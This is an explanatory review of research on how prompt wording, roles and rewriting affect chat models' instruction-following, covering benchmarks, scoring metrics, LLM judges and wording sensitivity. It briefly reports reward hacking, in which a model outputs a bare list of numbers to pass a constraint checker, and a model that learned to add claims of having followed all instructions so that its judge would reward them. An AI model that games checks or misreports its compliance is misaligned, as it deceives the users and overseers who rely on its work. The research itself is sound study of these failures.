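# Getting chat language models to follow complex instructions through prompt wording, assigned roles and second-pass rewriting

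## What does it mean to elicit instruction-following, and how is it measured?

A chat language model is a program trained to reply to written messages and do what their writers ask. Instruction-following is the degree to which the replies keep to the request, including both the task itself (write a summary, answer a question) and its conditions, such as a length, a format, a tone or a word to avoid. A *constraint* is a condition that someone can judge as met or unmet. A *guideline* is a longer document, originally written for people, that combines constraints with definitions, examples and exceptions.

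*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it may already have by changing its prompt, without retraining it. Prompt writers can reword the guideline, put a role such as "you are an annotator" in front of it, or split the work so that one prompt produces a text and another asks for a rewrite under further conditions. Advice to use these techniques is easy to find, but whether any of them works has to be tested. Testing is hard because "the model followed the guideline" can mean several things and every tool for checking it makes errors.

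### What the model receives

A chat model retains only text between replies. For each new reply, the surrounding software joins the *system prompt* (standing instructions, usually from a developer), the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long sequence, with markers showing where each part starts and who it comes from. The model then extends this sequence one word or word fragment at a time, and the added text is its reply.

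*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark (a standard test set) directly on this structure. Each task has an optional system prompt followed by alternating user turns and replies. A constraint can appear in the system prompt or any user turn, and it applies until the end of the conversation. The team fixed the earlier replies when it built the tasks, so the model under test writes only the last reply, and only that reply is scored.

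The model receives an assigned role, a rule and a request for a rewrite in the same form, as words at some position in the sequence. When a second prompt asks for a rewrite, the model receives its old answer as text, followed by the new request, and generates a complete new reply rather than editing the old one. The new reply can break any rule that the old one followed.

A model that has only learned to continue text does not necessarily follow the instructions in it, and may well continue a list of six rules with a seventh. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good replies, and reward replies that do what the request asks. How the model responds to a given wording depends on those examples, and the training generalizes only partly beyond them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a model on rules such as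 "at most N sentences", with N between 20 and 40, and then tested it with N between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than models whose training had covered the tested numbers, even though a person would see both ranges as the same rule. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly found that small, carefully selected training sets improved knowledge and answer quality, but that the full, unselected set remained better for following exact rules. This suggests that, for such rules, broad coverage matters more than the quality of individual examples.

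Training also determines whether a model follows a rule or does the task well when it can't do both. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. Nothing in the request indicates whether the rule or the quality of the recipe matters more. Many models write a decent recipe but repeat words. Models trained heavily with rewards for following checkable rules tend to obey the rule and write a worse recipe.

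### Six rules for a paraphrase

Suppose an online shop wants paraphrases of questions that customers send in, to test whether its help-desk software recognises the same question in different words. The staff write a guideline with six rules:

1. Write exactly one sentence.
2. End it with a question mark.
3. Use between eight and fifteen words.
4. Keep every order number exactly as the customer wrote it.
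5. Ask for the same things as the original: add nothing, drop nothing.
6. Sound like a customer and not like a company.

One customer wrote: "My parcel for order 4417 hasn't arrived yet. Can I still cancel it and get my money back?"

The shop could give a model only the guideline and the question. It could put a role in the system prompt, "You are an annotator who writes paraphrases for a customer-service dataset", and then send the same six rules. Or it could let the model write its paraphrases, then send a second prompt asking for a rewrite without the words "order", "cancel" and "refund".

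A good reply to the bare guideline is "Order 4417 still isn't here, so can I cancel it for a refund?", which follows the guideline in thirteen words. A good rewrite is "4417 still isn't here, so can I call it off and get my money back?", which is exactly at the fifteen-word limit. A poor rewrite is "Is there any news about 4417, which still hasn't arrived?" It is one ten-word sentence that avoids all three forbidden words, keeps the number and ends with a question mark, but it no longer asks to cancel the order.

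### Why a reply breaks a rule

A model may break a rule because it lacks the ability to follow it, and rules about individual words are a plausible example. Pyatkin and colleagues started from an open model with 8 billion parameters that followed 7.0% of such rules in their test. After reinforcement learning on other checkable rules, it followed 48.1%. It would be surprising if better phrasing could have raised the score as much, although training can also bring out an existing ability that prompts had not.

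A model can also fail because it misreads the request. Rule 4 protects order numbers, which a model could take to mean either "4417" or "order 4417". On the second reading, the later ban on "order" makes the guideline impossible to obey. Rewording the guideline fixes this and is cheaper than using a stronger model.

Models sometimes break instructions that they are able to follow. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a Twitter post "with no hashtags". GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open model Mistral 7B all included hashtags, including #NoTagNeeded from GPT-4-Turbo. All four can write a post without hashtags and the instruction is clear, so the more likely explanation is that they add hashtags by default, since posts of that kind usually have them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures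 the effect of such defaults on newer models. All 12 models in its main test followed rules less often when the rules went against their default behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 85.9% overall to 78.6% on those rules. The overall score somewhat overstates how well each model follows instructions, because a model that ignored the rules entirely would still get credit for those that match its default behaviour.

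Results on ComplexIF also suggest that models can fail at instructions they are able to follow. In the half of the benchmark that covers qualities such as tone and audience, Xu and colleagues kept a task only if Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at least one fully compliant reply in up to eight attempts. When they later tested the same model on those tasks, it passed 76.5% of them. Disagreement between the judges who marked the replies explains some of the gap, but in the remaining cases the model failed at tasks it had already done once. Scores also depend on settings. Turning on reasoning mode, in which the model works through the request at length before answering, raised the open model Qwen3.5 27B's score on the benchmark's format rules from 22.3% to 37.6%.

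### Rules that a program can check

Three questions about the shop's paraphrases are easy to confuse: whether the reply follows the stated rules, whether its content is correct (for instance, whether the model sorts questions correctly into "cancellation" and "delivery" when the shop asks it to), and whether a person or another model likes it. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others, and each needs its own kind of measurement.

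The first question is the easiest to automate. Rules 1 to 4 of the paraphrase guideline can each be checked with a few lines of code. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark made entirely of such rules. It has 25 types of constraint, including a minimum number of words, a required keyword, no commas, and output in JSON, a standard data format. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints. The team attached the constraints to simple tasks, removed combinations that made no sense, had a model rephrase each prompt, and then checked and edited the results by hand. They point out that without the rephrasing, one could not tell whether a model was good at following a rule or only at following one phrasing of it.

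IFEval also fixed the way in which most later work counts. *Strict accuracy* is the share of replies that meet every constraint in their prompt. *Per-constraint accuracy* is the share of single constraints that the replies meet, over all replies together. If v(i, j) is 1 when reply i meets its constraint j and 0 when it does not, then for N replies with k constraints each:

- strict accuracy = (number of replies for which v(i, 1) × v(i, 2) × … × v(i, k) = 1) / N
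- per-constraint accuracy = (sum of all v(i, j)) / (N × k)

For example, testing ten replies against the paraphrase guideline's six rules takes 60 checks. If six replies meet every rule, two miss one each, one misses two, and one misses three, there are seven misses. Per-constraint accuracy is then 53/60, or 88.3%, and strict accuracy is 6/10, or 60%.

If the same seven misses were spread over seven replies, one in each, per-constraint accuracy would still be 88.3%, but strict accuracy would fall to 30%. If they were concentrated in two replies, strict accuracy would be 80%. So neither number determines the other, and which one matters depends on the use. If the shop throws away any paraphrase that breaks a rule, strict accuracy gives the share it can keep. If an employee repairs the misses by hand, per-constraint accuracy is a closer measure of the work. On real requests to chat assistants,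 Ferraz and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 91.9% per constraint but 78.8% strict, so about one reply in five broke at least one constraint.

The strict accuracy defined above is what Zhou and colleagues call "prompt-level strict-accuracy", but they use "strict" only to contrast with "loose". Loose scoring also accepts a reply if it passes after the program removes bold and italic markers, the first line ("Sure, here it is:") or the last line. This avoids penalizing harmless additions, but it can also hide a real failure, since a reply that is too long may pass once a line is removed. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 76.9% on prompt-level strict accuracy and 83.6% when each constraint was scored separately.

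IFEval is now mostly of historical interest. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on its 25 rule types. To test this, they built IFBench, which adds 58 new rule types to 300 prompts from real users. Some of the new rules are difficult, such as one that requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. Models that did well on IFEval, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. In another version of IFBench, the model receives a task and an answer, then a request to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint, as in the shop's second prompt.

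Scores have risen since then. Grok 4.3 leads the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranking with 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Combinations of the same rules remain difficult. ComplexIF takes its format constraints from IFBench and places up to three of them at different points in a conversation. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all of them in 48.4% of tasks.

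A program that counts words does not measure whether they answer the question. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the IFBench requests with and without the added rule, and had three strong models rate from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had only the request, it wrote an explanation that scored 9.33. When it was also told to include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which gets full marks from IFBench but 2.00 for quality. Across the models compared, those that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality.

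Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since nobody could write a good recipe without repeating a word, but an explanation can include five numbers and still be good. Yoon and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards only passing the program's checks. In their experiments with five small model configurations, such training raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% and lowered average quality from 4.5 to 3.0. A high IFBench score is thus good evidence that a model can produce text of a required form, but weaker evidence that the shop would want the text. The rewrite about order 4417 has the same problem, since it is poor but passes every check that code can make.

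### Comparing labels with people's labels

Checking rules 5 and 6 requires a reader. Suppose trained staff read 100 paraphrases and mark each one "same meaning" or "changed meaning". Labels from people whose answers count as correct are called *gold labels*. They can also be used when the model's whole task is to label text according to a *codebook*, a guideline that defines categories. In both cases, we measure how well a second set of labels matches the gold labels.

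Simple agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose 80 of the 100 paraphrases keep the meaning and 20 change it. A checker that always answers "same" agrees with the staff 80% of the time but misses all 20 paraphrases that change the meaning.

The *F1 score* avoids this by looking at one label at a time. Suppose a better checker flags 16 paraphrases as changed, and 12 of them really are. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 12/16, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real changes that it finds, is 12/20, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

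F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

The F1 for the label "same" is 0.93. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, here 0.80, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. The checker that always answers "same" gets a macro F1 of 0.44.

*Cohen's kappa* starts from agreement and subtracts what two labellers would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label:

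kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The better checker agrees with the staff on 88 paraphrases, including 12 that both label "changed" and 76 that both label unchanged. The staff label 20% of the paraphrases "changed" and the checker labels 16%, so by chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.704 of the cases. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa describes this checker better than the 88% agreement does, because the checker misses 8 of the 20 faulty paraphrases.

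### A model as the judge

Human readers are slow and expensive, so most tests of rules like 5 and 6 now use another model, an *LLM judge*. It receives the request, the reply and a checklist of single questions drawn from the guideline, and answers yes or no to each. This leaves the judge less room for general impressions than asking it for a mark out of ten.

For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write all 1,645 prompts and a checklist of up to 20 items for each. Some prompts contain six or more instructions in one message. Others depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation or on a system prompt. The published scores are strict accuracies, meaning that a reply passes only if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks every item as met. GPT-5 averaged 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. GPT-5 scored 86.9% on single messages but 72.8% on system prompts. The experts kept only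 prompts that a model had failed during writing, so these scores understate how well models handle everyday requests.

Long guidelines are still hard for newer models. ComplexConstraints is a benchmark of professional requests in which some rules depend on others or apply only under certain conditions. Each of its 75 public prompts comes with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, according to *LIFT* (2026), a paper on a related benchmark. *Benchmarks*, published by the training and test data company Surge AI, ranks GPT-6 Astra first on ComplexConstraints at 70.8% and Gemini 4 Argon second at 70.3%. In another Surge AI test, where a model acts as an agent under a 100-page company handbook, Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 52.3%.

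A checklist can only test for requirements that someone thought to list. Park, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TRUEBench*, describe a translation task from an older benchmark whose two stated rules are to output only the translation and to translate the numbers too. A Chinese text can satisfy both and still drop or change part of the meaning, because "translate correctly" seemed too obvious to list. TRUEBench's own checklists include such unstated requirements, and a model fails the whole task if it misses one item. All 31 models tested passed fewer than 70% of the tasks. Rule 5 serves the same purpose in the paraphrase guideline, since without it the rewrite that left out the cancellation would break no rule.

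Ferraz and colleagues tested how well judges decide whether a reply meets a single constraint. They built a test set, EvalJudge, from their benchmark RealInstruct, which consists of requests that real users had sent to chat assistants. EvalJudge has 294 requests with 982 constraints, and replies from two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two pools of crowd workers labelled every constraint as met or unmet. The researchers also labelled every constraint themselves, rechecked the 28.3% of cases where the crowd workers and the GPT-4 models had disagreed, and used their own final labels as the gold standard. The replies met 81.4% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would be right about four times out of five.

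| Judge | Macro F1 (%) | F1 on unmet constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First pool of crowd workers | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Second pool of crowd workers | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time, with reasoning | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time, no reasoning | 72.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all constraints at once, with reasoning | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B, one constraint at a time, with reasoning | 53.7 | 21.9 |
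| Approves everything | 44.9 | 0.0 |

The best model judge did about as well as the weaker pool of people and cost $8.30 instead of $300. GPT-4-Turbo was much better at detecting broken rules when prompted to check the constraints one at a time and write out its reasoning first. Mistral 7B was barely better than approving every response. This matters when a small model checks its own work, as in some versions of DeCRIM, the repair method that Ferraz and colleagues propose in the same paper.

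The people did not agree with each other very well either. Kappa was 0.44 between the two pools and 0.50 between GPT-4-Turbo and the majority human label. Whether a post is "funny and mean", or a paraphrase sounds like a customer, is partly a matter of taste, and no judge can agree with people more reliably than people agree on an answer. Any judge's agreement with people on such rules will therefore stay well below 100%, and a difference of a few points between two prompts may be no larger than the disagreement among people.

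These judges date from 2024, and the replies they marked came from weak models whose mistakes may have been easier to see. Later figures are not dramatically better, though they are not strictly comparable. He and colleagues compared o3-mini's judgments on checklist items with expert labels and got an F1 of 0.72. An off-the-shelf Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.52, which rose to 0.73 after training on experts' judgments. They also found that, during reinforcement learning, a model began adding remarks to its replies saying that it had followed all instructions, and the judge rewarded these remarks. The team had to add an item to every checklist forbidding them.

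Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B judge the same replies. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 94–96% of checklist items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64 because most items pass under any judge. Changing the judge moved a model's strict accuracy by 7.1 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 nearly always the harshest, yet all three ranked the 14 models in almost the same order. Comparing two prompts under one judge can therefore be informative even if that judge is too lenient. If the shop tested its bare guideline with one judge and its annotator role with another, a gain of seven points could come from the change of judge alone.

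## How much does the wording of an instruction change whether it is followed?

Rule 3 of the shop's guideline sets a length of "between eight and fifteen words". The staff could have written "no fewer than eight words and no more than fifteen", or "avoid any length outside eight to fifteen words". Chat models often treat these three versions differently, even though a person would read them as the same rule. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model and on how unusual the wording is.

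Researchers first saw the effect of prompt wording in tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are scored by the share of correct answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews this early work. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting of prompts (separators, capital letters, spacing) and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased prompts on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts even for Llama-2-70B-chat, a large open model from 2023.

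These results come from old models and measure whether answers were correct, so they don't show how wording affects whether a model follows rules. A model could correctly name the capital of France under every wording and still miscount the words in its reply.

### One rule in twelve wordings

The most direct evidence comes from WISE, a test that Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. It has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The team sent each request to each model three times under every wording of the length rule, changing nothing else and using no system prompt. A program counted the words by splitting the whole reply at the spaces. Because each prompt has only one rule, the share of replies that pass, which the team calls compliance, equals strict accuracy.

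The team tested thirteen models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main figures leave out two small Gemini models, whose saved replies averaged two to four words whatever length the prompt required. The team could not rule out a fault in how it had collected those replies.

It first tested six wordings on the remaining eleven models, then four more on the same models, and finally two longer positive sentences on nine of them. Each run included the plain wording "Answer using exactly N words" for comparison.

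| Wording | Compliance (%) | Plain wording, same run (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 | 49.5 | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 | 49.5 | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words (nine models) | 48.2 | 54.9 | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 | 49.5 | −8.6 |
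| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 | 49.5 | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9 | 49.2 | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | 34.0 | 49.2 | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N (nine models) | 36.7 | 54.9 | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 | 49.5 | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | 25.2 | 49.2 | −23.9 |
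| Use no word count except N | 18.7 | 49.2 | −30.5 |

(The team calculated the differences before rounding.) The two runs of the plain wording on the eleven models scored 49.5% and 49.2%, so chance variation between runs is small compared with most of the gaps. The exceptions are the first two wordings in the table. One scored slightly above the plain wording and the other slightly below it, but the 95% intervals for both differences include zero, so there may be no real difference in either case.

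Even the plain wording fails half the time on sentences of at most twelve words. The set-up was demanding because the team switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped replies at 120 tokens (words or word fragments), which left little room to draft a sentence and count its words before answering. With reasoning on, the current models would probably do much better on every row, and the gaps might shrink, but nobody has yet run WISE that way.

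The failures are small and look like mistakes a person might make. When asked for the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain wording, but used six words, "Jupiter is the largest planet here", under "avoid using any number of words other than 5". When asked for the chemical symbol of gold under "use no word count except 5", GPT-5.5 answered only "Au". Replies of one or two words made up 9.3% of replies under that wording, compared with 0.5% under the plain one.

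### Why "don't use negatives" is too simple

The table only partly supports the common advice to say what to do rather than what not to do. Most of the bad wordings contain "avoid", "no" or "not", but the best wording is a double negative, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words", and one of the "avoid" wordings lost only 2.6 points. A positively worded sentence lost 18.2 points when the number moved to its end.

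Zhan and colleagues conclude that several properties of a sentence act together: its length, the position of the number, whether it contains a negative, and what the negative applies to. Their wordings change more than one of these at a time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The differences in the table could also come from how familiar models are with the phrase "exactly N words". Every wording that contains it lost at most 6.7 points, and every wording without it lost at least 8.6, whether the sentence was positive or negative. Models may have seen this phrase very often in training and "no word count except N" hardly ever. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on one range of numbers carries over only partly to another, and the same may be true of phrases. However, this pattern was spotted after the fact in a dozen sentences that were not chosen to test it. A proper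 test would put the familiar phrase into long, late and negative sentences and remove it from short, plain ones.

Individual models also differ from the average, sometimes widely. In the nine-model run, Claude Opus 4.8 followed the plain wording 80.7% of the time and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" 83.0% of the time. Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence cut its success rate to 35.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, fell from 49.3% with the plain wording to 5.0% with the "avoid" wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well wherever the number appeared (59.3% and 60.0%).

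Ordinary prohibitions seem to be mainly a problem for weaker models. The three models that did best with the plain wording, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 67.8% with it and 68.4% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words". GPT-4o mini fell from 53.7% to 38.3%, and Mistral Small from 24.7% to 7.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, though strong in other respects, also fell, from 55.0% to 29.7%. The odder constructions hurt the top three as well. They averaged 32.7% with "Use no word count except N", about half their average with the plain wording in the same run.

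A similar pattern appeared with a rule that the reply contain a given keyword exactly once. Six models followed the rule 77.4% of the time when it was worded positively, 55.3% when it was worded with "do not" and 44.3% when it was worded with "avoid". Most of the extra failures were replies that left the keyword out altogether, apparently because the models applied the prohibition to the word itself rather than to the number of times it appeared. With negative wording, GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%.

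The other rule allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, which is close to the shop's rule 3. On this rule, the same six models scored 89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6%. Wording can make less difference when the rule is easier to meet, and the difference between the positive and the "do not" version was within the margin of error. Awkward wording would therefore hurt the shop's staff more in a rule about an exact length than in one about a range.

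### Whether people read the same rule

One could object that the models are right because the wordings differ in meaning. "Avoid" can express a preference, so a careful reader might take "avoid using any number of words other than 5" as less strict than "exactly 5".

Zhan and colleagues asked five annotators whether six of the wordings, at each of the four lengths, required exactly N words. The annotators made 120 judgments in all, without seeing the names of the forms. Each wording got "yes" at least 90% of the time. "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both got "yes" every time, yet model compliance was 12.2 points lower with the second.

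That comparison is the clearest in the study because human disagreement cannot explain the drop. The check did not cover "do not use more or fewer than N words", "never use more or fewer than N words" or the double negative. Few readers would doubt what those require, but that is a common-sense judgment the check did not test. The panel was also small, with only five English speakers. Still, their answers make it unlikely that ambiguity explains drops of 20 or 30 points, since even the wordings with the largest losses were clear to them nine times out of ten.

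### Worst-form compliance and changed rankings

As Zhou and colleagues noted when they built IFEval, a test with a single phrasing cannot show whether a model follows the rule or only that phrasing. Zhan and colleagues propose reporting more than one number. For a set of wordings F, let C(f) be the share of replies that meet the rule under wording f. Then

- worst-form compliance = the smallest C(f) in F
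- wording gap = the largest C(f) in F − the smallest C(f) in F

For the first six wordings, worst-form compliance is 28.9% and the wording gap is 50.1 − 28.9 = 21.2 points. With the extra "avoid" and exclusion wordings included, worst-form compliance is 18.7% and the gap is 30.5 points. Both numbers depend on which wordings are tested. Adding a wording can only lower worst-form compliance or leave it unchanged, and a sufficiently perverse one would bring any model close to zero. The team therefore recommends the measure for a declared list of wordings, not as a universal ranking of models.

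The effect on comparisons between models is harder to dismiss. If a wording made the rule harder for every model to the same degree, the scores would fall and the order would stay the same. Instead, "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models that had no tie, or about 13 of the 55 possible pairs among eleven models. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. The mildest of the five wordings in this comparison still reversed 7.4% of pairs. Someone choosing a model for the shop on the strength of a few points' advantage in a single-wording test could easily choose the wrong one. (The later section "When a model breaks a guideline, is the prompt at fault or the model?" takes up testing with several prompts.)

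### Everyday rewording

Hardly anyone writes "use no word count except five". A test with more natural variations gives a milder picture, at least for strong models.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++ from the prompts of IFEval. A model wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrase the request, three add a harmless condition, and three change a detail of the rule or the task, such as "around 450 words" in place of "at least 400". A second model, which could see the checking code, filtered out faulty variants. The measure is *reliable@k*, the share of tasks on which a model passes all k related prompts.

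GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of the prompt on only 78.4% of tasks. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Some of the versions change the request itself, so these drops don't measure the effect of wording alone. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings on 90.4% of tasks, so on 5.5% of tasks it followed the original but failed at least one rephrasing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that figure was 13.2%.

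Reliable@k requires four successes instead of one, so it would fall even if all four wordings were equally good. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would have passed all four on 0.959⁴, or 84.6%, of tasks. The real figure is higher because the failures are concentrated on the same difficult tasks. WISE compares average success under different wordings, so its gaps mean that some wordings work less well.

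A pilot experiment by the same team also suggests that wording is not the only reason why a model fails to follow an instruction. The team varied the length it requested from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" was enough to make many test cases fail, although the sentence was otherwise the same and the second limit was slightly easier to meet.

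In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, or 132,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the variants, Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok-4-fast scored each answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less between versions, a pattern the team called a scaling law. A straight line relating the two measures explains 70% of the variation.

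The figure is less informative than it looks. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 35, the average is 85 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 16. If the one bad answer also scored 90, the average would rise to 90 and the spread would fall to zero. Scores with a ceiling will tend to show a smaller spread when the average is higher, whatever the cause of the bad answers. The variants also do more than reword the instruction. Some add irrelevant stories, some add typing errors, and some deliberately make the request vaguer. The judge compared all 11 answers with the original instruction, so an answer to a vague version could lose marks for missing something that its own prompt had played down.

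In the study, stable, high-scoring instructions contained more technical terms and more explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". When an automatic rewriter added such language to coding prompts, the judge's average score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the spread fell from 13.0 to 7.7. For creative writing the spread halved, but the average dropped from 78.9 to 72.6. Part of the gain in stability comes from asking for something narrower. In one example, a request for a function to sort a list became a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Answers to the second request will resemble each other more, which is good if the user wanted QuickSort.

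### Is the scoring at fault?

The sharpest criticism of this research, made in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), is that unreliable scoring makes stable models look sensitive to wording. The paper tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Many earlier studies had scored answers by pattern matching, or by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options without reading its reply. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong because its form is unexpected.

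On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, probability scoring gave the small open model Gemma 2 anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when Gemini 2.0 Flash read the replies and compared them with the right answers. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates (1 when the order never changes) rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge model's, so a judge model was not essential.

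So a good part of the sensitivity reported in the older literature was probably never there, but the same data show that some of it remains. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time on 73% of questions, which the team reads as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, the verdict changed with the template at least once. That share was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Averages hide these changes when gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

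The objection is weak for most of WISE. A judge may reasonably accept "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" as the same answer, but a six-word sentence breaks a rule that asks for five words. The program counts the whole visible reply, so an introduction such as "Here is the answer" could make a good sentence fail, but such openings appeared in fewer than 0.4% of replies under every wording. More generally, Hua and colleagues treat a correct answer in an unexpected form as noise, but a rule about form forbids exactly that kind of answer. Both findings can be true, since rewording may have little effect on whether a model answers correctly and still change a good deal about how it presents the answer.

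The objection does apply to one part of WISE, a further test in which the reply had to be a valid JSON object with specified fields and nothing else. The "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6%, against 16.1% for "do not" and 13.1% for the positive version. Zhan and colleagues present this as a reversal of the wording effect.

In nearly all the failures, the program could not parse the reply. A typical cause was a code fence, the marks that make a chat window display text as code. A code fence would stop a program that expects bare JSON, but a person could copy the contents, so whether it counts as a broken rule depends on the use. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero under all three wordings, which reflects a formatting habit rather than an inability to write JSON.

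The reversal also comes from one model. GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% with the positive wording to 55.0% with "avoid". The average of the other five models barely changed, from 14.3% to 13.7%, and DeepSeek Chat, the only one that usually succeeded, did worse with "avoid". The probe is decent evidence that wording can change one model's formatting habit, but very weak evidence about whether "avoid" suits structural rules better than counting rules.

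### Why the same meaning produces different replies

A chat model gets the meaning of an instruction only from its words. It turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, and transforms them through a series of layers, the last of which gives a probability for each possible next word. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording start as different numbers, and they may not produce the same probabilities.

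Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put this in mathematical form. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two such prompts at some layer, and let p(y | h) be the probability that the model assigns to the correct next word y. If the two states are close, the difference in log probability is roughly the gradient (how steeply the log probability changes as the state changes) times the distance between them. That gives an upper limit:

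|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance between the hidden states of two paraphrased prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the limit on how much their answers could differ grew with it. If the distance had shrunk towards zero, the two prompts would have had to give nearly the same answer. Within each family of models, those with a higher limit also tended to be more sensitive to wording by an existing measure. Typing errors moved the hidden states most, stray spaces and punctuation moved them less, and synonyms moved them least.

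This account reasonably explains how sensitivity is possible, but not why one wording fails, because a high upper limit allows a large difference without causing one. The formula is also an approximation for states that lie close together, so it may not hold at a distance of 70. The paper contrasts language models with an image classifier whose layers do pull similar inputs together, but the classifier's states were scaled to length 1 before measuring, so no distance between them could exceed 2. The language models' distances are clearly on a different scale. Hidden states commonly get longer from layer to layer, so some of the growth in distance may reflect that rather than paraphrases drifting apart in any relevant sense.

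Liu and Chu's most direct evidence is that sensitivity fell when they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer. This confirms, as expected, that the difference passes through these states. All the models were small (at most 4 billion parameters) and most of the tasks were multiple choice, so the work doesn't directly explain why "exactly five words" succeeds where "no word count except five" fails. Familiarity from training remains the more concrete guess.

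Sadrieh adds an observation that any explanation has to fit: there is often no such thing as the best wording. Take ten questions and two wordings, and suppose that wording A gets the first five right and wording B the last five. Both score 50%, so a comparison of averages finds no sensitivity, yet the wording decided the result on every question. Sadrieh compares the average gap between best and worst wording on single examples with the gap between the best and worst wording overall:

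interaction = 1 − (overall gap / average gap on single examples)

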